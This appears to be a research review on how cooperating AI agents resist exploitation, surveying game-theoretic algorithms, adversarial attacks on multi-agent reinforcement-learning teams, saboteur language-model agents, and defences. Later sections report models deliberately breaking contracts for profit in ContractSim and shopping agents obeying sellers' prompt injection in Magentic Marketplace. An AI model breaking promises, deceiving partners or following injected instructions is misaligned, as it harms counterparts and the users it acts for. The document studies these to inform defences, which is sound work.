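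LAFF tries several strategies in order of potential payoff. If the most it can learn to get from an opponent stays below a chosen standard of fairness, it stops adapting and switches to enforcing the fair deal. Against the bully in Chicken, who never yields, it can keep daring in half the rounds. This lowers the bully's average payoff from 1 to 0.5, less than it would have got by taking turns. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, when a fair deal is enforceable, an opponent with a fixed bullying strategy can't average more than its fair share against LAFF in the long run. LAFF also still responds nearly optimally to several classes of fairer opponents.

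LAFF itself averages 0.125 against this bully, half its security value. This loss doesn't show up in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection there is both the safe move and the punishment. In Chicken, the safe move is to yield and the punishment is to crash. An agent that wants to deter bullies in Chicken can't also guarantee itself the security value against everyone, so DiGiovanni and Tewari drop that guarantee for opponents who would get more than their fair share if LAFF played safe.

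LAFF itself plays the bully when it meets a learner that accepts any terms. An algorithm can therefore resist exploitation without cooperating with agents that are easy to exploit.

### Risking only what the other side has given

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that an agent in a repeated zero-sum game can depart from equilibrium play to profit from a weak opponent, without any risk of ending up below the value of the game, if the game allows the opponent to make "gifts". Gifts are mistakes that leave the opponent worse off even against equilibrium play. An earlier paper had conjectured that such safe exploitation was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023).

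Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move averages 0 against an even mixture, so a player who mixes evenly never builds up a reserve. If we add a fourth move that loses one point to each of the other three, an opponent who plays it gives the agent a gift, a point that no competent player would give away. The agent can then stake that point on a guess, for example by playing paper against someone who seems to favour rock. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses the point and is back at the value of the game. A lucky win doesn't count as a gift, since competent players also lose rounds by chance.

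An agent can keep a similar account in the prisoner's dilemma, where its partner's cooperation counts as the gift. The agent gets 2 points more than its security value from a round of mutual cooperation, and loses 1 point relative to that value when it cooperates with a defector. Each round of mutual cooperation therefore offsets two forgiven defections. An agent that keeps this account can be much more forgiving than tit-for-tat and still never fall more than a point below its security value.

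But the agent shouldn't risk its whole reserve on one partner. Suppose a partner cooperates for 50 rounds, which builds up a reserve of 100 points, and then defects for the next 100 while the agent keeps forgiving. The agent finishes with 150 points from 150 rounds, exactly its security value. The partner finishes with 650, although steady cooperation would have earned each of them 450. Limiting how much of the reserve the agent will risk at a time would prevent this, but it would also cut off some honest partners during a run of bad luck.

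In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini describe an agent that predicts what the other player will do. It chooses its reply based on its confidence in the prediction and an explicit safety margin, the amount it is willing to lose if the prediction is wrong. Their method doesn't determine how large the margin should be. In the prisoner's dilemma, the margin has to be above zero because even a first offer to cooperate puts a point at risk.

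### Where the guarantees fail

Tit-for-tat's one-point loss applies to each partner separately. If 100 strangers each play one round and defect, tit-for-tat cooperates with all of them and earns 0, the same as an always-cooperator. One attacker who can return under 100 different names does the same damage. The agent could keep one running score for all strangers and stop cooperating when it falls too low, but then it would also refuse to cooperate with honest newcomers because of what earlier strangers did.

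Conditional cooperation also depends on knowing what the partner did. Powers and colleagues assume that after every round each player sees everyone's actions and its own reward. But a company buying parts may not know whether a faulty batch came from a dishonest supplier or from bad luck. If honest suppliers deliver a bad batch one time in ten, a dishonest one can cheat one time in ten without standing out. Under the dilemma payoffs, a buyer who tolerates this averages 2.7 points and the cheat averages 3.2, for as long as they trade. The buyer's average is still well above its security value, but if the damage stayed hidden, the buyer would lose that protection too, because it wouldn't know when to retreat. An attacker might also manipulate the agent's beliefs directly. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) reports an experiment in which simple disturbances to agents' beliefs made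 the agents perform worse.

If a partner defects only in a known last round, tit-for-tat loses just 3 points, however long the game was. But a partner who expects defection in the last round has no future cooperation to preserve in the round before, so it may as well defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The agent can still limit its losses to one point, but it may have nobody to cooperate with. Games that end at an unpredictable time avoid this problem if another round is likely enough.

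The guarantees concern averages over many rounds with limited payoffs, so they give little protection when one round matters more than all the others. For example, an attacker could cooperate for 99 ordinary rounds and then defect in a final round where every payoff is a thousand times larger. An agent that cooperates throughout earns 297 points before the last round and 0 in it, whereas defecting throughout would have earned it at least 1,099. Had the agent compared the 1,000 points at risk in the final round with the 198 it had gained from cooperation, it would have refused to cooperate in that round. To make that comparison, it needs to know the stakes in advance. If the loss is irreversible, such as a deleted archive or an emptied bank account, the agent may have no later rounds in which to recover.

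Finally, some attackers don't care about their own payoff. Tit-for-tat's one-point limit still holds against them, because it doesn't depend on the opponent being rational. But retaliation doesn't deter an attacker who will defect throughout just to deny the agent the gains of cooperation. In Chicken, such an attacker would keep crashing into LAFF, which relies on making exploitation unprofitable.

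The safest reply is to always play for the security value, but the agent then forgoes the gains from cooperating with ordinary partners. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes that the agent assume each opponent will, with some probability, play as harmfully as possible, and will otherwise play in its own interest. A probability of zero gives ordinary equilibrium play, and a probability of one gives the most cautious play possible. The agent must estimate this probability itself, and it has little evidence to go on when an attacker has no history.

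## How much harm can one adversary do to a cooperating group?

Tit-for-tat can limit its losses to a defector because it has only one partner and can stop cooperating without hurting anyone else. A member of a team often can't do this. If three robots are carrying a table and one starts pulling the wrong way, the other two can't stop helping it without dropping the table.

An adversary inside a team can stop doing its share of the work, which hurts the team's performance however well the others play. It can also lead its teammates into mistakes, which better training might prevent. Most studies report only the total damage, so separating the two effects takes some care.

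### How teammates come to depend on each other

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, every agent on a team receives the same reward. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) explain in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared reward encourages coordination but makes it hard to tell which agent's actions earned it. Many algorithms therefore use information about the whole team during training, but afterward each agent acts only on what it can observe.

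Throughout training, an agent's teammates share its goal, so it learns to rely on their usual behavior and has no reason to learn to check it. For example, in a standard test called cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without communicating. If an agent sees a teammate heading for the nearest landmark, it should go to a different one. An adversary that approaches a landmark and then turns away can therefore leave its teammates poorly placed to cover all three.

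Teams can also miscoordinate without an adversary. Gross and colleagues look for starting positions where agents trained on the same reward predict very different amounts of it, and find that the team is unusually likely to do badly from these positions.

### Replacing one member

In the most direct attack, the adversary takes over one member and trains it to minimise the team's reward. The other members' policies stay fixed, like the victim's policy in two-player attacks.

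Liu, McCalmon and colleagues compared this attack with three others in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One replaces the member's actions at random moments. Another replaces them when the member strongly prefers one action over the rest, which suggests that the choice matters. The third trains the member to change its teammates' next actions as much as possible. They tested the attacks on teams trained with MADDPG and QMIX, two standard algorithms that use information about the whole team during training.

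One compromised member cut the team's reward by 33 per cent in cooperative navigation, by about 86 per cent in a game of deception, and by 84 to 89.6 per cent in a StarCraft II battle. These figures come from the attack on strongly preferred actions, not from the agent trained to minimise the team's reward. The attacker replaced every action in these tests, so timing can't explain the damage.

Much less interference was enough to make the team lose most StarCraft battles. Without an attack, it won 95.5 per cent of its battles. The table shows how often it won when the attacker changed a quarter of one soldier's actions.

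| Attack | Attacker has the team's policies | Attacker must estimate them |
|---|---|---|
| **Random moments** | 32% | 47.5% |
| **Strongly preferred actions** | 18% | 13.5% |
| **Trained to change teammates' actions** | 19% | 13.5% |
| **Trained to minimise team reward** | 21% | 52.8% |

When the agent trained to minimise the team's reward had to estimate the other agents' policies, it did less harm than random interference, so its result is a poor estimate of the most harm one member could do.

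The StarCraft battle pits three soldiers against three. In most of the attacks, the compromised soldier runs away until its teammates are dead and then walks into enemy fire. Two soldiers facing three would often lose even if they responded perfectly, so the third soldier's absence alone may account for much of the damage.

Cooperative navigation gives better evidence that the attack also affects the other agents. Without an attack, the three-agent team covers 1.61 landmarks on average. If each member contributes equally, losing one should leave about 1.07, but the attacks left only 0.49 to 0.69, so the two loyal agents must have played worse too. In one replay, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived at another, and a loyal agent spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks.

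### Leading the others astray

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack that aims at the teammates' mistakes directly. The attacker can't choose which member it controls and doesn't know the others' weights or rewards. It learns to predict their next actions by watching them, and trains on

attacker's reward + λ · influence,

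where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The influence term is high when the teammates' predicted actions are close to a set of target actions. A second learning agent, which is present only during training, chooses these targets by trial and error to do the team as much long-term harm as possible.

Mutual information measures how much an attacker's action reveals about a teammate's next action. Li and colleagues used it to measure the attacker's influence, but removed the part that rewards the attacker for learning to anticipate its teammates, since an attacker can do this without changing their behavior. With that part included, the attack did worse than an ordinary adversarial policy in a simulated running task.

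The full method beat the earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten soldiers against eleven, it split the team so that some soldiers reached the enemy before the rest. The survivors then spread their fire over many targets instead of killing one enemy at a time.

The team also tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove off and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine loyal robots followed the hostile one and gathered with it instead. This effect is modest, but the hostile robot's absence can't explain it.

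Later attacks exploit the way teammates help each other. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts one agent and then the teammates best placed to help it. In one StarCraft battle, those teammates were a healer, a guard and two soldiers fighting the enemy attacking the first victim. The victim died without healing or protection, and a QMIX team lost. A team trained against the attack adapted and won. This attacker has more power than a single traitor because it interferes with several members in turn.

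*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attack on teams that must keep a measure of danger, called the safety cost, below a limit. Loyal agents can often compensate when a teammate behaves dangerously, so the attack searches for actions that remain harmful even when the loyal agents compensate as well as they can. It then slightly alters what the compromised agents observe so that they choose those actions. Because the attack involves tampering with sensors and reading the agents' weights, it isn't strictly an adversarial policy.

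With one of six agents compromised, one team's safety cost rose from 66.1 to 106.5 while its reward barely changed, from 526 to 530, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the attack. However, random noise of the same size raised the cost to 95.8, and results varied so much between episodes that the attack's advantage over noise is uncertain. For another team, noise had no effect on safety, but the attack raised the cost from 0 to 8.3. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost from a single step of attack. The limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents and linearly with the size of the changes to their observations.

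### One greedy member in a shared fishery

Groups of language-model agents usually haven't trained together, so they have no learned habits of teamwork to exploit. They coordinate by talking, which lets a saboteur make promises and break them.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four agents shared a resource, such as a stock of fish, that would run out if they took too much. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents negotiated and then decided how much to take. One agent followed one of six uncooperative strategies: taking too much while sounding polite, lying about its plans, making threats, punishing others even at a loss to itself, grabbing resources first, or panic buying.

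A separate system wrote several complete plans for the saboteur, discarded those that broke the rules, and chose the best based on likely profit, persuasiveness and difficulty of detection. It revised the plan after every round. A simple plan without these steps did much less damage.

The paper's main result is that cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds, while uncooperative strategies caused collapse within 1 to 7. The first half of that is true only of the two GPT models:

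| Model | Average rounds survived, all cooperative | Average rounds survived, one saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini** | 12 | 6.0 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 12 | 5.2 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 10 | 3.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 8 | 2.0 |
| **Mistral Large** | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 1 | 1.0 |

The Mistral 7B group collapsed after one round with or without a saboteur, so the saboteur could not make the outcome worse. In the GPT groups, which give the cleanest comparison, one saboteur in a group of four at least halved how long the resource lasted. Taking too much and grabbing first caused the fastest collapses. Lying took longer to cause a collapse, and punishment did the least damage because the saboteur used it only when someone else broke the rules.

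The saboteur probably hurt itself as well. Each member of a cooperative GPT group collected 120 units. With a saboteur, the average fell to 55 for GPT-5-mini and 48 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the three loyal agents collected equal amounts, the reported levels of inequality imply that the saboteur took about 100 units. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different runs, but it suggests that a self-interested agent would have done better to cooperate for all 12 rounds.

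### Trusting a known traitor

A stag hunt is a game in which players score highest by cooperating, but only if everyone cooperates. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four language models play five rounds. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3, and one that hunts the stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts a hare. Before each round, every agent broadcasts one word. One agent is a saboteur that always broadcasts "stag".

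A saboteur that always hunts a hare makes group success impossible, so the fall in group cooperation to zero follows from the rules. The more informative result is how often the other agents kept hunting the stag:

| Saboteur | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| **One, always defects** | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
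| **One, defects half the time** | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| **Two, always defect** | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the betrayal as soon as they saw the first round's results. El Mir and colleagues report that about half of the loyal agents nevertheless went on cooperating, but that figure averages all five rounds, including the first, when nobody had yet seen a betrayal. From the second round on, the average was about 38 per cent.

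Even 38 per cent is high, because hunting the stag alongside a constant defector always earns 0. Persisting is a mistake rather than generosity, since the hunt needs all four players and so the other loyal agents gain nothing either. In the last round of one game, after four failures, Qwen's reasoning cited the repeated cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hares for the rest of the game in every trial, while Llama did so in 3 of 13 trials and Qwen in 2 of 15. Mixtral and DeepSeek averaged 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for Llama and Qwen. GPT-4o was less consistent. It often defected before any betrayal in one set of groups, but usually kept cooperating in larger ones. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

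The group can't exclude the saboteur in this game, so identifying it isn't enough. Gossip and reputation would help only if the others could hunt without it.

### Why intermittent defection can pay

The saboteur that defected half the time averaged 2.64 points a round, 11 per cent more than its partners' 2.37. Each figure is uncertain by more than 0.7 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. In this experiment, a selfish attacker would have done better by hunting a hare every round, which guarantees 3 points. Constant defection was also the better choice for an attacker that only wanted to cause harm, because it left the partners with 1.5 points a round.

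Sabotage could have benefited the saboteur if its partners had been more patient. If they had all kept hunting the stag, the saboteur would have averaged 6.5 points, getting 10 in half the rounds and 3 in the rest, and its partners would have averaged 5. Its occasional cooperation gave them some reason to stay, since hunting the stag is worthwhile whenever the chance that everyone else will join in is above 30 per cent. But as each agent lost confidence, the others became less likely to succeed. By the second round, 62 per cent of the loyal agents were hunting the stag. If they chose independently, the chance that a given loyal agent's three partners would all join in was about 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.62, or 19 per cent.

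Even with patient partners, the saboteur would have earned less than the 10 points available from full cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is more favourable to cheats, because a defector gains directly from a partner's cooperation. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but forgives half of all defections. With the usual payoffs, a partner who always cooperates averages 3 points a round, and so does one who always defects. A partner who alternates between the two averages 3.25. It gets 5 each time it defects, because the agent always cooperates after a cooperative move, and an average of 1.5 each time it cooperates.

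### Training with unknown traitors

One defence is to include traitors in training. If every agent trains as though all its teammates were hostile, it becomes too cautious, because an attacker rarely controls the whole team. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, instead have each agent estimate who is hostile as it plays. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' term for a component that may fail in any way, including maliciously.)

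At the start of each episode, chance decides which member, if any, is a traitor. The others don't know the result. Each chooses its policy to maximise

Σ p(θ | H) · min V(θ), summed over θ,

where θ is one possibility about who is hostile and H is everything the agent has observed. V(θ) is the reward the team can expect in that case, and the minimum runs over everything the traitor might do. In effect, the agent prepares for the worst from each teammate in proportion to how suspicious that teammate looks.

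Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a teammate is hostile, and the teammate then retreats. If hostile agents retreat half the time and loyal agents 5 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 53 per cent. A second retreat raises it to 92 per cent. In practice, agents don't know these frequencies, so a neural network learns to estimate the chance of hostility from what the agent has seen.

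Li and colleagues tested the method in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. The fourth soldier makes the battle a fairer test, because three loyal soldiers remain if one turns traitor. They then froze each team and trained new attackers against it. The defended teams earned close to the maximum possible under attack and did as well as teams whose members knew who the traitor was. Other teams made avoidable mistakes. In one battle, a traitor drew two soldiers away from the fight, leaving the third to face three enemies alone.

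With no traitor present, the defended teams performed about as well as teams trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm with no such defence. This is the best evidence so far that a team can resist a traitor without getting worse at cooperating. A small drop in performance could go unnoticed in the StarCraft test, though, because four soldiers against three have some room for error.

The method also assumes a single traitor that stays hostile throughout the episode. Li and colleagues prove that in the long run the method does at least as well as a policy that never updates its suspicions, provided the method's suspicions converge on the truth. But teammates can't learn to suspect a traitor that behaves loyally until the decisive moment. They may also raise false alarms, because a damaged robot may retreat for the same reasons that a traitor would. On expelling suspects, Liu and colleagues similarly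 note that an agent may behave oddly only because it can't see what its teammates see.

### Checking messages

Language-model agents can also defend themselves by checking what their teammates say. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents that discuss a multiple-choice question for three rounds and then vote. Two are malicious and argue for the same wrong answer. They can't outvote three loyal agents who all choose correctly, so they need at least one of the three to be misled or make an honest mistake.

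The attack was already very effective when the malicious agents worked separately. The groups answered 35.7 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. When the malicious agents coordinated, this fell to 30.3 per cent. In each round, a coordinating agent assesses whether its ally's argument is strong. If so, it endorses the argument to create a false impression of consensus. Otherwise, it offers a new one.

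The defence, called STAR, has a language model check every sentence of every message. The model corrects sentences that appear false and adds up its confidence that each one is wrong. If an agent's total passes a threshold, the other agents see the corrected version of its message, and the agent loses its vote. With STAR, the groups answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly under either attack.

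Correcting messages helps a group more than removing votes, because malicious agents have often persuaded someone before the vote. Under the coordinated attack, groups that corrected messages but let everyone vote scored 62.7 per cent, while groups that removed suspects' votes but left their messages unchanged scored 42.5 per cent.

STAR uses about twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an undefended discussion. Even a group with no traitors uses most of these extra tokens, because the checker has to read everything. The group's accuracy may also fall if the checker "corrects" true statements or takes votes away from honest agents. Luo and colleagues report that STAR catches more than 70 per cent of malicious agents, but that figure doesn't include the honest agents that STAR wrongly accuses.

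Restricting who can hear whom would limit a liar's reach without a checker, but it can reduce cooperation even when nobody is lying. El Mir and colleagues tried this in the stag hunt with no saboteur. All four agents hunted the stag in 70 per cent of rounds when everyone could see every message, but in 5 per cent when each agent knew that it could see only its two neighbours' messages. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, the group succeeded every time.

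The researchers conclude that the harm comes from knowing that messages are hidden rather than from losing the information in them. But the instructions given to the agents may have caused some of the needless defection by warning some of them to be careful. The agents that knew about the restriction were also told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, while the others weren't told how many players there were.

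## How easily are today's language-model agents exploited?

Researchers designed the saboteurs in the shared fishery and the stag hunt to do damage. Most counterparts a deployed agent meets, such as customers, suppliers and other people's software, are only trying to get a good deal, and nobody has trained them to exploit that agent. If they can still take advantage of the agent, its weakness is easy to find.

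### Twenty-five models in ten games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and in three others players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The remaining three involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded.

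Each prompt explained the rules in words, listed all the earlier rounds and asked for a move. The moves had arbitrary letters instead of names such as "cooperate", so that the names would not affect the models' choices. A match usually lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this.

The average cooperation rate across the ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemma experiments.

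Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. Cooperation averages 55 per cent for Anthropic's models, 32 for Google's and 28 for OpenAI's. But it ranges from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent across OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3 to 56.8 across Google's six, so the developer is a weak predictor of any one model's cooperation. Upgrading can also change an agent's behaviour sharply. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 56.8 in version 3.

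Some of the differences between models come from the study's design. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five matches per pairing. Nine more expensive models played only the fixed strategies, once each. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72 per cent of the time, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 only 50 per cent. After the first round, Opus cooperated 68 per cent of the time and Haiku 37 per cent. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each kind as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time. The difference in opponents may therefore explain nearly half of the gap.

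### Why a cooperative model can be hard to exploit

A model's exploitability depends on how it responds to defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after betrayal only 4.5 per cent of the time, although Affonso presents it in one figure as a model that does so. Several models that were less cooperative overall cooperated after betrayal far more often.

These response rates give a rough idea of how a partner should treat each model. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after its partner defects. Under the usual payoffs, a partner who always cooperates averages 3p points a round, and one who always defects averages 1 + 4q.

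| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperates (p) | After partner defects (q) | Constant cooperator earns | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| **Ministral 14B** | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
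| **DeepSeek R1** | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| **LLaMA 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

The earnings are only illustrative, because Affonso's response rates combine ten games and many kinds of opponent. Even so, the most cooperative model in the table gives its partner the strongest reason to cooperate. A constant defector earns the most against Ministral 14B, DeepSeek R1 and LLaMA 3.3 70B, which cooperate much less overall. These models forgive fewer than a quarter of defections. That would be safe if they reliably repaid cooperation, but Ministral and DeepSeek repay it only about half the time, so a partner has little to lose by defecting.

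LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation. This looks like a failure of reasoning, since it helps neither a selfish player nor a generous one. An exploiter can gain almost nothing from GPT-5 Nano, but the model also gives up nearly all the gains from cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash almost never forgives, which protects it from defectors, but one accidental defection could end its cooperation with a good partner.

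The models also differ in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten, much like that of the self-interested attacker that cooperates with tit-for-tat until the final round. Fairness and mutual benefit still appeared in the reasoning of Anthropic's models at the end, which suggests that they are disposed to cooperate. Affonso acknowledges that they may instead not have worked out what the last round implies.

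### Comparison with human players

A model can cooperate in every round without being exploitable if its partner does the same. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. The payoffs were close to the usual ones, with 4 points instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator. Gao and Raffo called the two moves blue and yellow, and instructed each model to maximise its own points.

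Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, both with a fixed partner and with partners presented as changing. It scored 300 points each time, which is possible only if its partner also cooperated in every round. Tit-for-tat would have produced the same record, so the experiment cannot show how Qwen would respond to defection.

People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners changed, since a player can't punish a stranger they won't meet again. The models mostly failed to make this adjustment. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, while Phi's rose from 28 to 50. For models told to maximise their own points, this is probably a failure of reasoning, and it could leave them open to exploitation by a series of strangers who each defect once.

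The comparison has limits. The prompt asked the models to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy. When partners changed, the opponent was also a model without memory, so the two settings differed in more than the partner's identity. The models are also much smaller than the ones companies usually deploy as agents.

### Breaking contracts with honest partners

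Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, in a setting closer to business. In their simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract for regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer can pay in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in even weeks. Ingredients may spoil, deliveries to the caterer may fall short, and prices may change.

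The two sides can't talk or renegotiate after signing, and there are no refunds or courts. The basic prompt instructs each agent to maximise its own utility or profit.

Sajja and Zimmermann studied how agents keep contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones and pairing the agents with rule-based counterparts. One counterpart, the conditional complier, keeps the contract until the other side breaks it. Another, the exploiter, never pays or never delivers. The table shows how the models treated each counterpart.

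| Model | Broke the contract first, as customer | Broke the contract first, as supplier | Retaliated against an exploiter, as customer | Average loss to an exploiter, as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 27.2% | 41.7% | 89.5% | $19.60 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 44.4% | 16.1% | 99.2% | $11.40 |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 90.0% | 28.9% | 100% | $0 |

The first two columns show the share of games in which the model broke the contract even though its counterpart, a conditional complier, had kept it. As suppliers, all three models eventually retaliated in every game against a customer who never paid.

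As the customer, GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the meals. By then the supplier had nothing left to withhold, so the customer lost nothing by breaking the contract. It finished with an average of $366, compared with $344 for a rule-based customer that honored the contract. Suppliers broke contracts for different reasons. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, and then deliberately stopped.

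The models broke contracts about as often when the chance of being able to fulfil them was 95 per cent as when it was 55 per cent, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. Sajja and Zimmermann had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classify the reasoning behind each first breach. It classified 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, averaged over the three models. Among suppliers, the share was 89 per cent for Claude Opus 5 but only 28 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which more often ran out of ingredients or money. Gemini's supplier breaches are therefore mostly planning failures, while most of the others reflect a willingness to break a promise for profit. The classification is preliminary and excludes 63 breaches by GPT-5.6-Sol's customers for which there was no usable reasoning.

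### Trust and exploitation in the same agent

The same model can exploit honest partners and be exploited itself, which complicates the idea that language models are too trusting. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke the most contracts with honest customers, but it also lost the most to customers who never paid, an average of $19.60 from a starting budget of $20 or $40. It kept buying ingredients after the first payment failed to arrive, while GPT-5.6-Sol bought nothing.

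Retaliation also protects an agent less here than it protects tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, because a customer has to pay before the first delivery. When the supplier never delivered, even the rule-based conditional complier lost an average of $56 of its $200 budget, and Claude Opus 5 lost $72. A customer that kept paying lost $145.

Paying first can still be sensible. The rule-based customer gained $144 with an honest supplier, so its policy makes money on average when more than about 28 per cent of suppliers are honest. Part of the loss to a supplier who never delivers comes from taking this reasonable risk. Claude Opus 5 lost a further $16 because it kept paying after the supplier had failed to deliver.

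Agents also lost money through their own poor reasoning in negotiations, which can happen even when the counterpart isn't trying to exploit them. In a separate set of 162 negotiations between pairs of models, 159 ended in a contract, but about 15 per cent of those contracts left at least one side no better off than with no deal. In one environment with highly variable costs, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple rule-based negotiator did better. Agents also sometimes passed over a good offer and later accepted a worse one.

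### What a sentence of guidance changes

Sajja and Zimmermann then added instructions to the prompts. In one, they told agents to avoid being the first to break the contract and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. In another, they told agents that the game was repeated and that a breach might cost them future contracts. With this guidance, breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

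Keeping contracts also reduced the agents' earnings. With both instructions, customers' earnings fell towards those of the rule-based customer that kept its contracts, while suppliers' earnings fell well below those of the rule-based supplier that did the same. Much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking promises. The suppliers' shortfall suggests they were worse than the rule-based supplier at keeping a contract profitably.

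Other advice had little effect. Telling agents to plan for several possible outcomes did not significantly reduce breaches. Telling them to stop following the contract once the other side had broken it also made no significant difference, presumably because most agents already did so. When Sajja and Zimmermann advised negotiators to plan for problems such as missed deliveries, the agents added suitable clauses, but these barely improved the chance of fulfilling the contract.

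The models' tendency to break contracts therefore depends heavily on their instructions. When they were told to maximise profit and faced no penalty for a breach, they often treated promises as optional. Adding one sentence to the instructions removed most of this behaviour, but an operator who profits from breaches may not want to add it.

### Sellers who flatter, frighten or reply first

In ContractSim, both sides can see payments and deliveries. A shopping agent must also decide which claims to believe. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where some agents shop on customers' behalf and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. The main experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses.

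A customer wants certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and values the complete order at twice its average price. If the dish usually costs $11, the customer values the order at $22 and gains $11 by paying the usual price. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses whatever the agent paid.

Some sellers used manipulation. They claimed awards they had not won, invented reviews, spread fear about competitors or wrote text disguised as instructions to the shopping agent. This last method is called prompt injection. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement gives the results by model:

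- Claude Sonnet resisted every kind of manipulation. (The text names version 4 and the chart version 4.5.)
- Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, but strong prompt injection affected some of its purchases.
- GPT-4o sent every payment to the manipulative seller under prompt injection.
- GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b did the same, and false awards and reviews also increased what they paid manipulative sellers.

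The agents failed because they reasoned poorly, not because they were generous. Their task was to find the cheapest business that met all the requirements, and neither an award nor a competitor's supposed scandal changes which business that is. Ignoring such claims would not hurt honest sellers in this market.

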